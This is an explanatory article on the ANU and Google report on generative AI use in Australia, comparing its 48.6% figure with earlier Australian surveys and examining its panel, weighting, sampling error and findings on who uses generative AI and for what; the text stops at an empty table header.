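# The ANU and Google report on generative AI use in Australia

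## Generative AI use in Australia before October 2025

*AI Adoption in Australia* (2026), by Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, is a report on how Australians use generative artificial intelligence (AI) and what they think of it. Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra wrote it in partnership with Google. They surveyed 3,577 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% had used generative AI at least once. The university publicised the findings on 9 July 2026.

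Several earlier surveys had also estimated that about half of Australians used AI. They asked different questions and chose their samples differently, and some counted all kinds of AI, not only generative AI.

### What the surveys count

Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a user's prompt. A developer trains a model on a very large body of existing material, and the model uses patterns in that material to compose something new. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Herrington and colleagues defined generative AI similarly for their survey, giving ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the image generator Dall-E as examples.

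AI also includes tools that people use without typing a prompt, such as email filters, face recognition and the systems that choose posts for a social media feed. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of 47 countries, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues found that 90% of people used social media and that 47% were unaware of the AI behind it. Answers to survey questions about "AI" therefore depend partly on what respondents think the word covers.

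Surveys also differ in how much use they require to count someone as a user. "Ever used" is the loosest measure, since it includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023. A question about the past year leaves out people who tried a tool and gave it up before then, and weekly use comes closer to habit. "Regular" use has no standard meaning, and Gillespie and colleagues set the threshold at once every few months. The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. In the same set of answers from the 47 countries, 80% of people had intentionally used AI tools, 66% used them at least every few months, and 38% used them weekly or daily.

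A survey confined to generative AI shows a similar spread. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) between 5 June and 15 July 2025. Australia was not included. On average, 61% had ever used a standalone system such as ChatGPT, up from 40% a year earlier, and 34% had used one in the past week, up from 18%. Weekly use was 59% among people aged 18 to 24 and 20% among those aged 55 and over.

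People also encounter generative AI without choosing to, because companies build it into products people already use. The most common example is the written summary at the top of search results. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 54% of respondents had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 20 percentage points more than had used a generative AI system. The share was 29% in France, where Google had not yet launched its AI summaries. Exposure to embedded AI depends heavily on when companies introduce it, so it is weak evidence of whether people want the technology.

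Some researchers try to count only deliberate use. Gillespie and colleagues included the word "intentionally" in their question and told respondents not to count AI working behind the scenes, such as in email filters or search engines. Without such an instruction, respondents decide for themselves whether reading a search summary counts as using AI. These figures are also all self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people recall their own behaviour imperfectly and do not always understand the terms as experts do.

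### The Google and Ipsos surveys of 2023 and 2024

Google had been measuring generative AI use in Australia for two years before the ANU survey. Ipsos, a market research company, interviewed roughly 1,000 adults in each of 17 countries for Google between 19 October and 6 November 2023. It recruited them through online panels, whose members have agreed to take surveys, and through "river sampling", which recruits people from websites they are visiting. Ipsos (2025) repeated the survey between 17 September and 8 October 2024, conducting 21,000 interviews in 21 countries, according to Google and Ipsos' *Our life with AI* (2025).

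Google published the Australian results in *AI Adoption in Australia*, a company post with the same main title as the later ANU report. Of 1,000 Australians, 49% had used generative AI in the past year, up from 38% in 2023, a rise of 11 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. Two versions of an AAP story misstated this rise slightly. *Aussies beating America and Europe in AI race* gives it as "up 11 per cent", and Dudley-Nicholson's *Australians use AI more than Americans and Europeans* gives 13.

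The 11-point rise is probably too large to be due to chance. If both samples of 1,000 had been drawn at random from the population, chance alone would shift the difference between them by about four points in either direction. Panels and river samples are not random draws, so nobody can calculate the true margin of error in the usual way. But Ipsos used much the same method in both years, and a bias that stays the same largely cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other.

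The comparison with other countries is less reliable. AAP's story focused on Australia's lead over the US, where 29% had used generative AI in the past year, and Europe, where 42% had. For the same year, 2024, the Reuters Institute found that 31% of Americans had used it in the past week. Weekly use cannot exceed yearly use in the same population, so the two surveys must have reached different people or prompted them differently. The Reuters Institute's questionnaire named 13 tools, which may have helped people remember using one. *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025) put use across all 21 countries at 48%, up ten points from the year before, so Australia's 49% was close to the average.

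Google also reported that 74% of Australian users had used AI for work, most often for writing, and that 52% of Australians expected AI to benefit people like them, up from 46% a year earlier. But Dudley-Nicholson noted that 53% were concerned about its impact, ten percentage points above the global average.

### The KPMG and University of Melbourne study

Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne collected their data between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, and the university team ran it independently. In each country, between 1,001 and 1,098 people from research panels answered online, and the team matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region. The team asked respondents "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools", both in their personal lives and for their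 work or studies.

Half of the Australians surveyed used AI tools at least every few months. This result is usually shortened to "Half of Australians use AI regularly", which suggests more frequent use. The question also covered AI tools that are not generative, though general-purpose generative tools were by far the most common kind used at work. Gillespie and colleagues found that 49% of Australian employees regularly used AI at work.

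By this measure Australia, at 50%, was near the bottom of the 47 countries, which ranged from 43% in the Netherlands to 92% in India and Nigeria. The average for advanced economies was 58%, and the US (53%) and the UK (52%) were slightly ahead of Australia. The fieldwork took place within a few weeks of the Ipsos survey, in which Australia had led the US by 49% to 29%. The American figure therefore differs by 24 points between the two surveys, compared with one point for the Australian figure. The surveys' definitions differ in the same way for both countries, so the definitions alone cannot explain the reversal. Neither survey is a sound basis for saying whether Australians are ahead of Americans or behind them.

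The study is best known in Australia for its findings on trust. Its Australian summary, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports that 36% of Australians are willing to trust AI, 49% accept or approve of it, and 78% are concerned about negative outcomes. The 36% is an average across four subjects, one of which was randomly assigned to each respondent: generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI systems in general. It is therefore not a measure of trust in chatbots, since it includes systems that most people never operate themselves.

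That partly explains how half the population could use AI tools while only about a third would trust AI. Another reason, according to Gillespie and colleagues, is that people tend to rate AI's technical ability more highly than its safety. In Australia, 54% believed that AI systems were competent and helpful, while 41% saw them as safe and secure. Someone can find a tool useful for drafting a letter and still doubt what it will do to privacy or jobs. Only 30% of Australians thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries.

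### The domain administrator's count

auDA, which runs Australia's .au internet domain, was the first of these bodies to report that a clear majority of adults had used AI. The research firm SEC Newgate surveyed 2,000 adults online in February and March 2025 for auDA's *Digital Lives of Australians 2025* (2025), and 56% had used AI. In the same annual survey, the figure was 24% in 2023 and 45% in 2024.

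The question's wording probably raised the figure. Respondents saw a list of purposes and said whether they had used "artificial intelligence (AI)" for any of them, and such a list reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. The most popular item, at 30%, was finding an answer to a question, which respondents could easily take to include reading an AI summary in a search engine. Another item was automating a task that would otherwise be done by hand, which software can do without generative AI. The question was therefore broader than auDA's heading for the results, "Majority of Australians now using generative AI". The series is more useful as a guide to the trend, and use by this measure more than doubled in two years.

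### The Digital Inclusion Index and the "AI divide"

All the Australian surveys so far took place online, which leaves out people who are not on the internet and reaches too few of those who seldom use it. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index was designed for those people. Researchers at RMIT University and Swinburne University of Technology produce it with the telecommunications company Telstra, and it scores how well Australians can access, afford and use digital technology. According to the index's *How we collect the data*, the team draws a sample of addresses, posts invitations and lets people answer online or on paper.

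The 2025 edition of the index, *Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025), was the first to include a question about generative AI. It reported that 45.6% of Australians had recently used a generative AI tool. "Recently" is vaguer than "in the past year" but stricter than "ever". The data came from 3,065 people in the main survey and two further samples of First Nations Australians, 807 in remote communities and 1,998 mostly elsewhere. Because First Nations people made up nearly half of all the interviews, the researchers used weighting, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population.

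Thomas and colleagues say the data behind the 45.6% figure were collected in 2024, but AIHW's *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*, a note by the government's health and welfare statistics agency, gives the period as February 2024 to May 2025. Generative AI use was growing fast in those months, so the figure is best read as an average over more than a year. Thomas and colleagues published it on 5 November 2025, after the ANU survey had closed.

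In *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows*, published that day, Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) compared the result with 39% from another Australian study of 2024 and 41% from a survey by the British media regulator. The result was higher than the other Australian study's and only a few points below Google's 49%, although one would expect a sample that includes people who are offline to produce a lower figure than an online panel. The long fieldwork period may partly explain this, since later respondents had had more time to try the tools.

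The "AI divide" in the title is the gap between people who use generative AI and those who do not, on the model of the older "digital divide" in internet access and skills. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *The AI Divide in Australia* (2025) sets out how wide it was:

- Among people aged 18 to 34, 69.1% had recently used generative AI, against 15.5% of those aged 65 to 74.
- The share was 62% for people with a bachelor's degree and 37.2% for those whose education ended with high school.
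- Professionals (67.9%) were more than twice as likely to use it as machinery operators (26.7%).
- Use was also below average among people with disability (33.9%) and First Nations people (36.6%).

People who spoke a language other than English at home were more likely to use generative AI (58.8%) than those who spoke only English (41.4%), contrary to the usual pattern of disadvantage. The researchers suggest that its value for translation may be the reason.

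Most users produced text (82.6%), while fewer made images (41.5%) or code (19.9%). Only 8.6% used a chatbot for conversation or social connection, but the share was 19% in remote areas. Hegarty and colleagues found that 13.6% of users paid for a subscription, which works out to about 6% of all adults.

Hegarty and colleagues argue that the divide could deepen inequalities, as people with few digital skills miss the benefits of AI and remain exposed to scams and deepfakes. The gaps are well documented, and in a better sample than most, but one round of questions cannot show whether they are widening. Young and highly educated people often take up a technology first, and the rest sometimes catch up. For example, the index's measure of digital ability for people aged 75 and over rose from 23.3 to 41.5 out of 100 between 2023 and 2025.

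### How the figures compare

Set side by side, the Australian figures look more alike than the questions behind them.

| Survey | Fieldwork | People surveyed | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Ipsos | Oct–Nov 2023 | about 1,000 | generative AI, past year | 38% |
| Google and Ipsos | Sept–Oct 2024 | about 1,000 | generative AI, past year | 49% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | just over 1,000 | AI tools, intentionally, at least every few months | 50% |
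| auDA | Feb–March 2025 | 2,000 | AI, for any listed purpose | 56% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Feb 2024–May 2025 | 5,870, in three samples | generative AI, "recently" | 45.6% |
| Herrington and colleagues | Oct 2025 | 3,577 | generative AI, ever | 48.6% |

The ANU figure is lower than the earlier surveys would suggest. "Ever used" is the broadest of these measures of generative AI use, since it includes everyone who used it recently or in the past year. ANU's survey was also the latest. If all the surveys were equally accurate, its result should have been clearly above Google's 49% from a year earlier. A halt in Australian growth during 2025 could explain the shortfall, but it would be surprising, because auDA's figure rose 11 points in the year to early 2025 and weekly use grew in all six of the Reuters Institute's countries.

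Differences in method are the more likely explanation. Some of the earlier questions also covered other kinds of AI, and the panels and samples reached different people. The three-point gap between the Digital Inclusion Index's 45.6% and ANU's 48.6% is not a reliable measure of growth, because the two percentages measure different things in different samples. A series that repeats the same question using the same method is safer evidence of growth. Australia had two such series before October 2025, Google's and auDA's, and both had risen by 11 points in their latest year.

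## How the October 2025 survey was done

The ANU survey was one round of ANUpoll, the university's long-running series of public opinion surveys. Herrington and colleagues worked with the Online Research Unit, an Australian market research company, to survey members of its Australian Consumer Panel. They began with a pilot on 8 October 2025, opened the full survey the next day and closed it on 19 October with 3,577 respondents.

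The researchers describe the weighted sample as nationally representative. They weighted it to match the adult population on age, sex, education and employment, but whether it also matches on technology use depends largely on who joins the panel.

### The panel

The Australian Consumer Panel is a non-probability, or opt-in, panel, which Herrington and colleagues do not mention. Nicholas Biddle, one of the report's four authors, had used the panel before. Biddle and Gray (2024) called it Australia's "most academically rigorous, non-probability panel" in *Perceptions of democracy and other political attitudes in Australia*.

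People join an opt-in panel by signing up, often after seeing an advertisement. The organisers of a probability panel choose people at random, for example by generating phone numbers, and invite only those people. Many decline, but people who would never have looked for a survey panel have a chance of being included.

ANUpoll used random selection for years. Pennay, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)*, describe the October 2015 round as a telephone survey of randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. From 2017 ANUpoll ran on Life in Australia, a probability panel whose members without internet access are interviewed by telephone. The Social Research Centre, which owns the panel and is part of ANU, says in *Life in Australia™* that the panel has more than 10,000 randomly recruited members.

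Biddle and Gray used the Australian Consumer Panel for an election survey in October 2024, and by October 2025 ANUpoll was using it too. For *Political and policy attitudes in an age of pessimism, March 2026* (Biddle and Gray 2026), they again worked with the Online Research Unit, surveying 3,662 adults. In their 2024 paper, they were cautious about trends between the new survey and older ones because the samples had been chosen differently. The same caution applies to comparing the October 2025 results with ANUpolls from the Life in Australia years.

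Herrington and colleagues do not explain how the Australian Consumer Panel recruits its members. WPP's promotional page *The Online Research Unit* advertises the company's panels as the largest in the industry and dates its work to 1999. Pennay and colleagues obtained general descriptions of recruitment from four opt-in panels, which they identify only by number. Those panels found members through online advertisements, billboards, direct mail, social media, loyalty programs and referrals, and paid them in points or money. On the two panels that disclosed how many members they had invited, fewer than one in ten invitees completed the survey.

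### The wording of the questions

Respondents first said how interested they were in emerging technology. They then read a short definition of generative AI that gave ChatGPT, Dall-E, Claude "and several others" as examples. The report's introduction also lists Gemini, which the definition did not name.

The survey named three examples of generative AI tools and referred to "several others", so someone who had used only Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot had to work out that it was one of the others. Three examples probably reminded fewer people of tools they had used than the 13 in the Reuters Institute's questionnaire would have, although anyone who knew the term "generative AI" would have needed little prompting.

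After answering questions about their views and understanding of the technology, respondents read an instruction that limited what counted as use to "your deliberate use of Generative AI", excluding the use of "tools or products that may incidentally have Generative AI embedded into it". By this definition, 48.6% said they had used generative AI. Herrington and colleagues print the instruction in full, but not the exact question that followed it.

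The instruction should have excluded people who had only seen an AI summary above their search results. But respondents were not told that search summaries were an example of embedded AI until later in the survey. Some products are also hard to classify. For example, an employee who clicks a button in a word processor to rewrite a paragraph is deliberately using embedded AI.

The ANU survey counted only deliberate use, which probably made its figure lower than a looser question, such as auDA's, would have produced. This does not fully explain why the figure was lower than earlier surveys would suggest, because Gillespie and colleagues set a similar limit and got a slightly higher figure, though for a wider range of AI tools.

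### Weighting

Herrington and colleagues weighted the answers by raking (iterative proportional fitting), which adjusts a sample to known population totals for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches them all. The totals for age and sex came from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' population estimates, those for education from the 2021 Census, and those for employment from the Labour Force Survey.

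An invented example shows how raking works. Suppose half of a population is under 50 and 30% has a degree. In a sample of 100 people, 60 are under 50 and 52 have a degree, so both groups are overrepresented.

| Group | People in the sample | After adjusting for age | After adjusting for education | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 36 | 30 | 18 | 19.2 |
| Under 50, no degree | 24 | 20 | 28 | 30.8 |
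| 50 and over, degree | 16 | 20 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 24 | 30 | 42 | 39.2 |

The first adjustment multiplies the weight of everyone under 50 by 50/60 and that of everyone else by 50/40, so that the two age groups count equally. Half of the weighted sample still has a degree, so the second adjustment multiplies graduates' weights by 0.6 and everyone else's by 1.4. This corrects the education totals but lowers the under-50s' share to 46%. Further rounds make smaller and smaller corrections until both the age and education totals are right. Each graduate under 50 ends up counting as about half a person, and each older person without a degree as 1.6 people.

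Weighting can have a large effect on a result. If 80% of the first group had used generative AI, 60% of the second, 40% of the third and 20% of the fourth, the share of users would be 54% unweighted and 46% weighted.

Raking corrects a sample only for the characteristics included in the weighting. Herrington and colleagues did not weight by place of residence or language spoken at home, both of which Pennay and colleagues included. In all eight surveys that Pennay and colleagues compared, the unweighted share of people from households that spoke a language other than English was 10 to 15 percentage points too low. Thomas and colleagues found that people who spoke another language at home were 17 points more likely to use generative AI. If the ANU sample had a similar shortage, and weighting on the other characteristics did not make up for it, the 48.6% would be roughly two points too low.

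The education totals also dated from 2021. Graduates were more likely than other people to have used generative AI, so each percentage-point rise in their share of the population since then would add about a quarter of a point to the result.

### Sampling error

Herrington and colleagues give no margin of error for the 48.6%. If the respondents had been a simple random sample of Australian adults, the usual formula would give:

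1.96 × √(0.486 × 0.514 ÷ 3,577) = 0.016

The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points either way, which gives a range from 47.0% to 50.2%. About 95 of every 100 random samples of this size would give a range that contains the true figure. Because this range includes 50%, the survey supports "about half" more firmly than "less than half".

Weighting widens the margin of error, because a result that relies heavily on a few people varies more from one sample to the next. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. In the invented example above, the 100 people have an effective sample size of about 83. In Accent Research's *Federal Political Snapshot* (2025), an online panel poll that finished the day before the ANU pilot began, weighting reduced the sample of 1,997 voters to an effective size of 1,641.

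Weighting reduced the effective sample sizes of the four opt-in panels that Pennay and colleagues tested to between 63% and 81% of their actual sizes. At those rates, the margin of error for the ANU figure would be between 1.8 and 2.1 percentage points. The ANU survey's effective sample size may have fallen by less, since Herrington and colleagues weighted on fewer characteristics. Results for users alone are less precise because only about 1,700 respondents were users, which gives a margin of error of at least 2.3 points for results near 50%.

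For the standard errors they did calculate, Herrington and colleagues used the bootstrap. A computer drew 250 new samples from the respondents, each the same size as the original, and recalculated the result for each one. The same person could be drawn more than once. The spread of the 250 results shows how much the estimate would vary by chance. But all the samples come from the same 3,577 people, so the bootstrap cannot detect that the panel attracts an unusual kind of person.

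### Bias

The margin of error formula assumes random selection. It measures error due to chance, which shrinks as the sample grows. If people who join panels differ from people who do not, a larger sample from the same panel will not remove the resulting bias.

A margin of error is better justified when respondents are selected at random. The Lowy Institute's *2025 Report* (2025), an annual poll by a foreign policy think tank, used the Life in Australia panel to survey 2,117 adults. It gives a margin of 2.1 points for a simple random sample and a "design effect" of 1.23, meaning that the variance was 23% larger than in such a sample. That raises the margin to about 2.4 points, which still does not account for people who refuse to take part. In their 2022 study, Pennay and colleagues calculated a response rate of 5.6% for Life in Australia, counting everyone who had declined to join the panel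 or had left it as nonrespondents.

The best way to measure bias is to ask questions whose answers are already known. In late 2022, Pennay and colleagues gave much the same questionnaire to eight samples and compared the results with benchmarks (reliable figures from sources such as official statistics). They looked at 13 measures of health, behaviour and attitudes, including smoking, life satisfaction and voting. After weighting, the four opt-in panels were wrong by an average of 6.3 to 8.1 percentage points, and Life in Australia by 5.6.

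Those errors are about four or five times the simple margin for the ANU figure. They varied widely between questions and panels. On daily smoking, one panel was wrong by 1.5 points and another by 11.8. Weighting reduced the average error on two of the opt-in panels by 0.2 points and slightly increased it on the other two.

Opt-in panels had done worse in an earlier round of the research, conducted mostly in 2015. Their average errors on similar measures were between 6.8 and 10.9 points, compared with 3.6 to 4.6 for surveys that used random selection. By 2022, three of the four opt-in panels were more accurate than two of the randomly selected samples, one recruited by text message and the other interviewed by video. Pennay and colleagues concluded that opt-in panels were generally less accurate, but sometimes only slightly. The Social Research Centre, which owns Life in Australia, ran the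 study and paid for most of it, so the finding that the gap had narrowed did not favour the main funder.

Biddle, Sinibaldi and Sheppard (2018) compared the two kinds of panel in *The social determinants of health and subjective wellbeing*. They observed that researchers were turning to easier and cheaper ways of finding respondents as response rates fell.

None of these results directly shows how well an opt-in panel measures generative AI use. Pennay and colleagues asked about internet and social media use but did not check those answers against benchmarks. This gap matters because everyone on an online panel uses the internet, and many regularly fill in online forms for small rewards. Panel members may well be more willing to try a chatbot than other people of the same age and education.

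The bias from leaving out people who are offline is easier to estimate. Suppose 5% of adults were offline and none of them had used generative AI. Weighting represents them with online people of similar age, sex, education and employment. If those people used generative AI as much as the average respondent, the survey would overstate use by 2.4 percentage points. But offline people are more often old, and few older respondents had used it, so the true error would probably be closer to one point. The difference between panel members and other internet users could be larger, but the published results don't provide a way to estimate it.

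### How the researchers compared groups

Many survey questions offered a scale of answers, such as five options from "very negatively" to "very positively". Herrington and colleagues used ordered probit models to find out which characteristics were associated with which answers. These models treat each answer as a sign of an underlying attitude that runs continuously from low to high. They estimate the points in that range where people switch from one answer to the next, and how far each characteristic shifts a person's attitude when the others stay the same. They do not assume that the steps between answers are equal.

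For example, 35.8% of all respondents had a positive or very positive general view of generative AI, and 9.8% had a very negative one. If a characteristic moved people up the line by half a standard deviation, the model would predict that, in a group that was otherwise the same, 55% would have a positive or very positive view and 4% a very negative one.

Women, people outside the capital cities and people born in non-English-speaking countries were less positive about generative AI, but those differences disappeared once Herrington and colleagues added interest in technology to the model. This does not prove that low interest caused the less positive views, since the survey measured both at the same time. The survey's vignette experiment gave firmer grounds for causal claims because the researchers varied the details of its scenario at random.

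### What the published report leaves out

Herrington and colleagues refer readers to two appendices, but the published PDF includes neither. Appendix Table A.10 should give the ordered probit results for the vignette experiment, and Appendix 2 should list the questions for the 15 interviews that accompanied the survey. The university's online record for the report lists no separate appendix or questionnaire. Without the table, readers can see which effects were statistically significant, but not the model's estimates of their size.

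Biddle and Gray gave more detail about their 2024 survey on the same panel. In the appendix, they reported a median completion time of 17 minutes and explained how they filled in missing answers on education and employment before weighting. They said the data would be available through the Australian Data Archive.

The report's introduction also describes a planned survey of organisations. It was to define AI more broadly, to include systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, because organisations buy many tools that are not generative. The report contains no results from such a survey, so its evidence on organisations comes only from the interviews. Herrington and colleagues also planned to use published studies to compare Australia with other countries, but the report does not include this comparison.

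## Who had used generative AI, how often and for what

By October 2025, 48.6% of Australian adults had deliberately used generative AI at least once. About half of these users, or roughly a quarter of all adults, used it at home every week. Young people and graduates were far more likely than others to have tried it.

### Age, education and place

Use varied most with age. Herrington and colleagues found that more than 70% of people under 35 had used generative AI, compared with 17.2% of those aged 65 to 74 and 12.3% of those aged 75 and over. Use also rose with education, from 24.5% of people who had not finished Year 12, the last year of school, to 47.3% of those who had finished it or held a qualification below a degree, and 66.7% of those with a degree. In the capital cities, 53.2% of people had used it, compared with 39.5% elsewhere.

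These groups overlap. Older Australians are less likely to have a degree, and people in the capital cities are on average younger and better educated than people elsewhere. Age and education therefore probably explain part of the gap between the cities and the rest of the country, though the published percentages don't show how much.

The pattern is better supported than the headline figure, because the Digital Inclusion Index found nearly the same pattern in a very different sample. Thomas and colleagues found shares within a few percentage points of ANU's for both the youngest adults and those aged 65 to 74. The results by education were also similar. Hegarty and colleagues reported recent use by 20.6% of people who had not completed high school, a third of the share among people with a bachelor's degree.

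Jessica Herrington, the report's lead author, said in ANU's announcement that the differences indicated "emerging digital capability divides". Since 2023, the gap between young and old had widened in percentage points but narrowed as a ratio. In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,041 Australian adults online and found that 40% of Generation Z had used the chatbot, but only 1% of Baby Boomers. By October 2025, 17.2% of people aged 65 to 74, all of them Baby Boomers, had used generative AI. The older group's rate had risen from a fortieth of the younger group's to about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different samples and YouGov asked only about ChatGPT.

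Herrington and colleagues found no association between gender and use. In YouGov's survey, men had been more than twice as likely as women to have used ChatGPT (34% against 14%). Two sources with other methods also suggest that the gap has closed. In its release *Democracy debates, macabre mushrooms, compelling conclaves, Trump tariffs and everything in between* (2025), Ipsos iris, which meters internet use for the advertising industry, reports an even split between men and women among visitors to AI websites and apps in April 2025. In *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026), the market research company Roy Morgan puts men at 50.3% of AI users.

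### Interest, understanding and attitudes

Women used generative AI as much as men did, although they were less interested in new technology. Among men, 61.5% said they were interested or very interested in "emerging technology", compared with 44.2% of women. The questionnaire's examples of emerging technology included quantum computing, autonomous vehicles, biotechnology and generative AI. Men were also a little more likely to say they had at least a moderate understanding of generative AI (34.3% against 27.8%). Evidently, many people start using a chatbot for a practical reason, even if they don't much like technology in general.

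Education had a strong association with all three attitudes in the table.

| Education | Interested in emerging technology | At least a moderate understanding of generative AI | Positive view of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish Year 12 | 35.2% | 17.4% | 20.4% |
| Year 12 or a non-degree qualification | 48.8% | 29.2% | 32.1% |
| Degree | 71.3% | 43.5% | 52.2% |
| All adults | 52.7% | 31.2% | 35.8% |

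Only 6.6% of adults said they understood generative AI very well. Another 24.6% claimed a moderate understanding and 45.7% a basic one, while 19.6% had heard of it but did not understand it and 3.5% had never heard of it. Herrington and colleagues report that "nearly three-quarters" had at least a basic or moderate understanding, but the first three answers add up to 76.9%. More adults had used generative AI than claimed at least a moderate understanding of it, so at least 17% of adults, or more than a third of users, must have used it with no more than a basic understanding.

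Opinion was divided, with 35.8% holding a positive view, 28.5% holding a negative one and 35.7% choosing neither. Positive views were most common among people under 35 (49.0%) and least common among those aged 55 and over (21.2%). People who spoke a language other than English at home were also much more likely to have a positive view than those who spoke only English (53.8% compared with 32.2%), and this difference remained after Herrington and colleagues controlled for interest in technology.

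Among users, 54.7% had a positive view of generative AI, compared with 18.7% of people who had never used it. Using it may improve people's opinion of it, but people who already like it are also more likely to try it, and a single survey cannot show how much each contributes to the gap.

### How often people used it

Herrington and colleagues asked users how often they used generative AI at work, as a student and at home.

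| Frequency | At work (users with jobs) | In study (users who are students) | "All users" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 9.8% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Most days | 23.4% | 28.6% | 18.9% |
| A day or two a week | 24.3% | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Less than once a week | 42.5% | 29.2% | 48.2% |

Students used generative AI most often, with 70.8% using it at least weekly for their studies. Of users with jobs, 57.5% used it at least weekly at work. Of all users, 48.2% used it less than once a week, including people who had tried it once and stopped.

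The remaining 51.8% of users were weekly users. As a share of all adults, that is:

0.486 × 0.518 = 0.252

About a quarter of Australian adults used generative AI at least once a week, and about 4% used it every day. Sampling error alone could make the weekly figure up to two percentage points too high or too low.

The quarter is probably too low, because the "all users" figures appear to cover only home use. The researchers asked about use at home, at work and for study, but they give no other results for home, the one setting that applies to everybody. The "all users" figures are also lower than those for work and study. That would be odd if they covered use anywhere, since a person who uses a chatbot every day at work uses it every day overall. Only users who neither work nor study could lower the overall figure.

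If, hypothetically, three-quarters of users have jobs, and workers who seldom use generative AI at home are as likely as other workers to use it weekly at work, then 43% of the users who don't use it weekly at home would do so at work. Counting them would raise weekly use from about 25% to 35% of adults. But people who use it often in one place probably use it often in the other, so the true figure is more likely to lie between 25% and 35%.

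In other countries too, many people who have used generative AI do not use it weekly. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 56% of those who had ever used a standalone system had used one in the past week.

### What people used it for

Looking things up was the most common use, both at home and in work or study. Herrington and colleagues asked users about twelve activities they might do while working, studying or looking for work, and about eight at home. The table shows some of these activities.

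| Activity | Had used it for this | Did so at least weekly |
|---|---|---|
| **Work, study or job search** | | |
| Searching for facts or information | 84.6% | 53.2% |
| Interpreting, translating or summarising text | 70.6% | 39.3% |
| Generating new ideas | 69.0% | 39.0% |
| Writing emails and other communications | 68.7% | 40.3% |
| Data analysis or visualisation | 58.2% | 32.1% |
| Coding | 41.9% | 24.1% |
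| **Home** | | |
| Seeking information or facts | 82.2% | 48.7% |
| Writing emails, text messages and so on | 60.3% | 31.2% |
| Translating languages | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| Making graphics | 51.0% | 25.1% |
| Planning holidays | 50.4% | 20.9% |
| Planning meals | 39.7% | 23.2% |

At home, 48.7% used generative AI to look up information every week, close to the 51.8% who used it weekly for any purpose. This also fits the view that the "all users" figures describe home use. Most regular users at home used generative AI at least partly as a substitute for a search engine.

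The weekly column is more useful for ranking the activities than as a literal count. One user in five said they planned holidays with generative AI at least once a week, and 3.1% said they did so every day, but few people plan holidays that often. Some respondents probably chose a frequency to show how readily they would use the tool, or hurried through a long grid of similar questions. If they answered the general questions about frequency in the same way, their answers would overstate weekly use. That would offset some of the use at work that the quarter figure leaves out.

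The percentages may also leave out some users. Respondents could say that they did not do an activity at all, but the published shares, from "never" to "every day", add up to 100% without that answer. Herrington and colleagues either dropped these respondents or counted them under "never". The coding figures suggest that they dropped them, because limiting the question to people who write code would raise the share who had used AI for it, and ANU's figure is 41.9%, compared with 19.9% of users in the Digital Inclusion Index.

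Users also picked the analogy that best described how they dealt with generative AI. Nearly half (47.1%) chose "information resource", in line with the activities above, followed by personal assistant (21.2%), collaborator (10.8%), friend or confidante (6.9%), advisor (5.8%) and coach (3.9%). The other 4.4% wrote their own description, including eight users who wrote "Enemy" and two who wrote "Nemesis".

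In answer to a separate question, 39.4% of users said they used generative AI "in a conversational way". They were not necessarily looking for company, since asking a chatbot a follow-up question could count as conversation. The share who thought of it as a friend is closer to the 8.6% of users in the Digital Inclusion Index who turned to a chatbot for conversation or social connection.

### Awareness of embedded AI

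Herrington and colleagues also asked everyone, including people who had never deliberately used generative AI, whether they were aware when they were interacting with embedded AI. Just over half (54.8%) said they were. The share was 72.8% among users and 37.8% among everyone else. It was higher among people under 35 (67.9%) than among those 35 and over (49.1%), and it rose with education from 38.3% to 64.8%.

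The answers measure respondents' confidence in recognising AI summaries more than their ability to do so. Respondents could not report summaries they had failed to notice, and the researchers did not test whether they could tell an AI summary from ordinary text.

The survey counted only deliberate use. Among non-users, 37.8% said they noticed embedded AI, and they make up 19% of all adults. Counting them as users would have raised the survey's headline figure to about 68%.

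### When people started

Herrington and colleagues asked users when they had first used generative AI, so their single survey provides a rough history of adoption. Of the users, 9.1% said three years ago or more, 23.5% two years ago, 35.1% one year ago, 18.8% six months ago and 13.5% less than six months ago. Adding these shares up from the earliest and multiplying by 48.6%, the share of adults who had used generative AI, gives the percentage of adults who had started by each date. The same method works for the survey's question about when people had first heard of generative AI.

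| By | Had heard of generative AI | Had used it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 22% | 4% |
| October 2023 | 50% | 16% |
| October 2024 | 79% | 33% |
| April 2025 | 88% | 42% |
| October 2025 | 97% | 49% |

By this measure, the share of adults who had used generative AI tripled between October 2023 and October 2025, to nearly half. Half had already heard of it by October 2023.

Surveys from those years, including YouGov's, found much higher use. Notley and Chambers surveyed a representative sample of 4,442 adults between January and April 2024 and described the results in *Most Australians are worried about artificial intelligence, new survey shows*. They found that 39% had experience with text-based services such as ChatGPT: 13% used them regularly and 26% had tried them. The next table compares the rebuilt curve with these results, assuming steady growth between the dates above.

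| Date | Rebuilt curve | Survey at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
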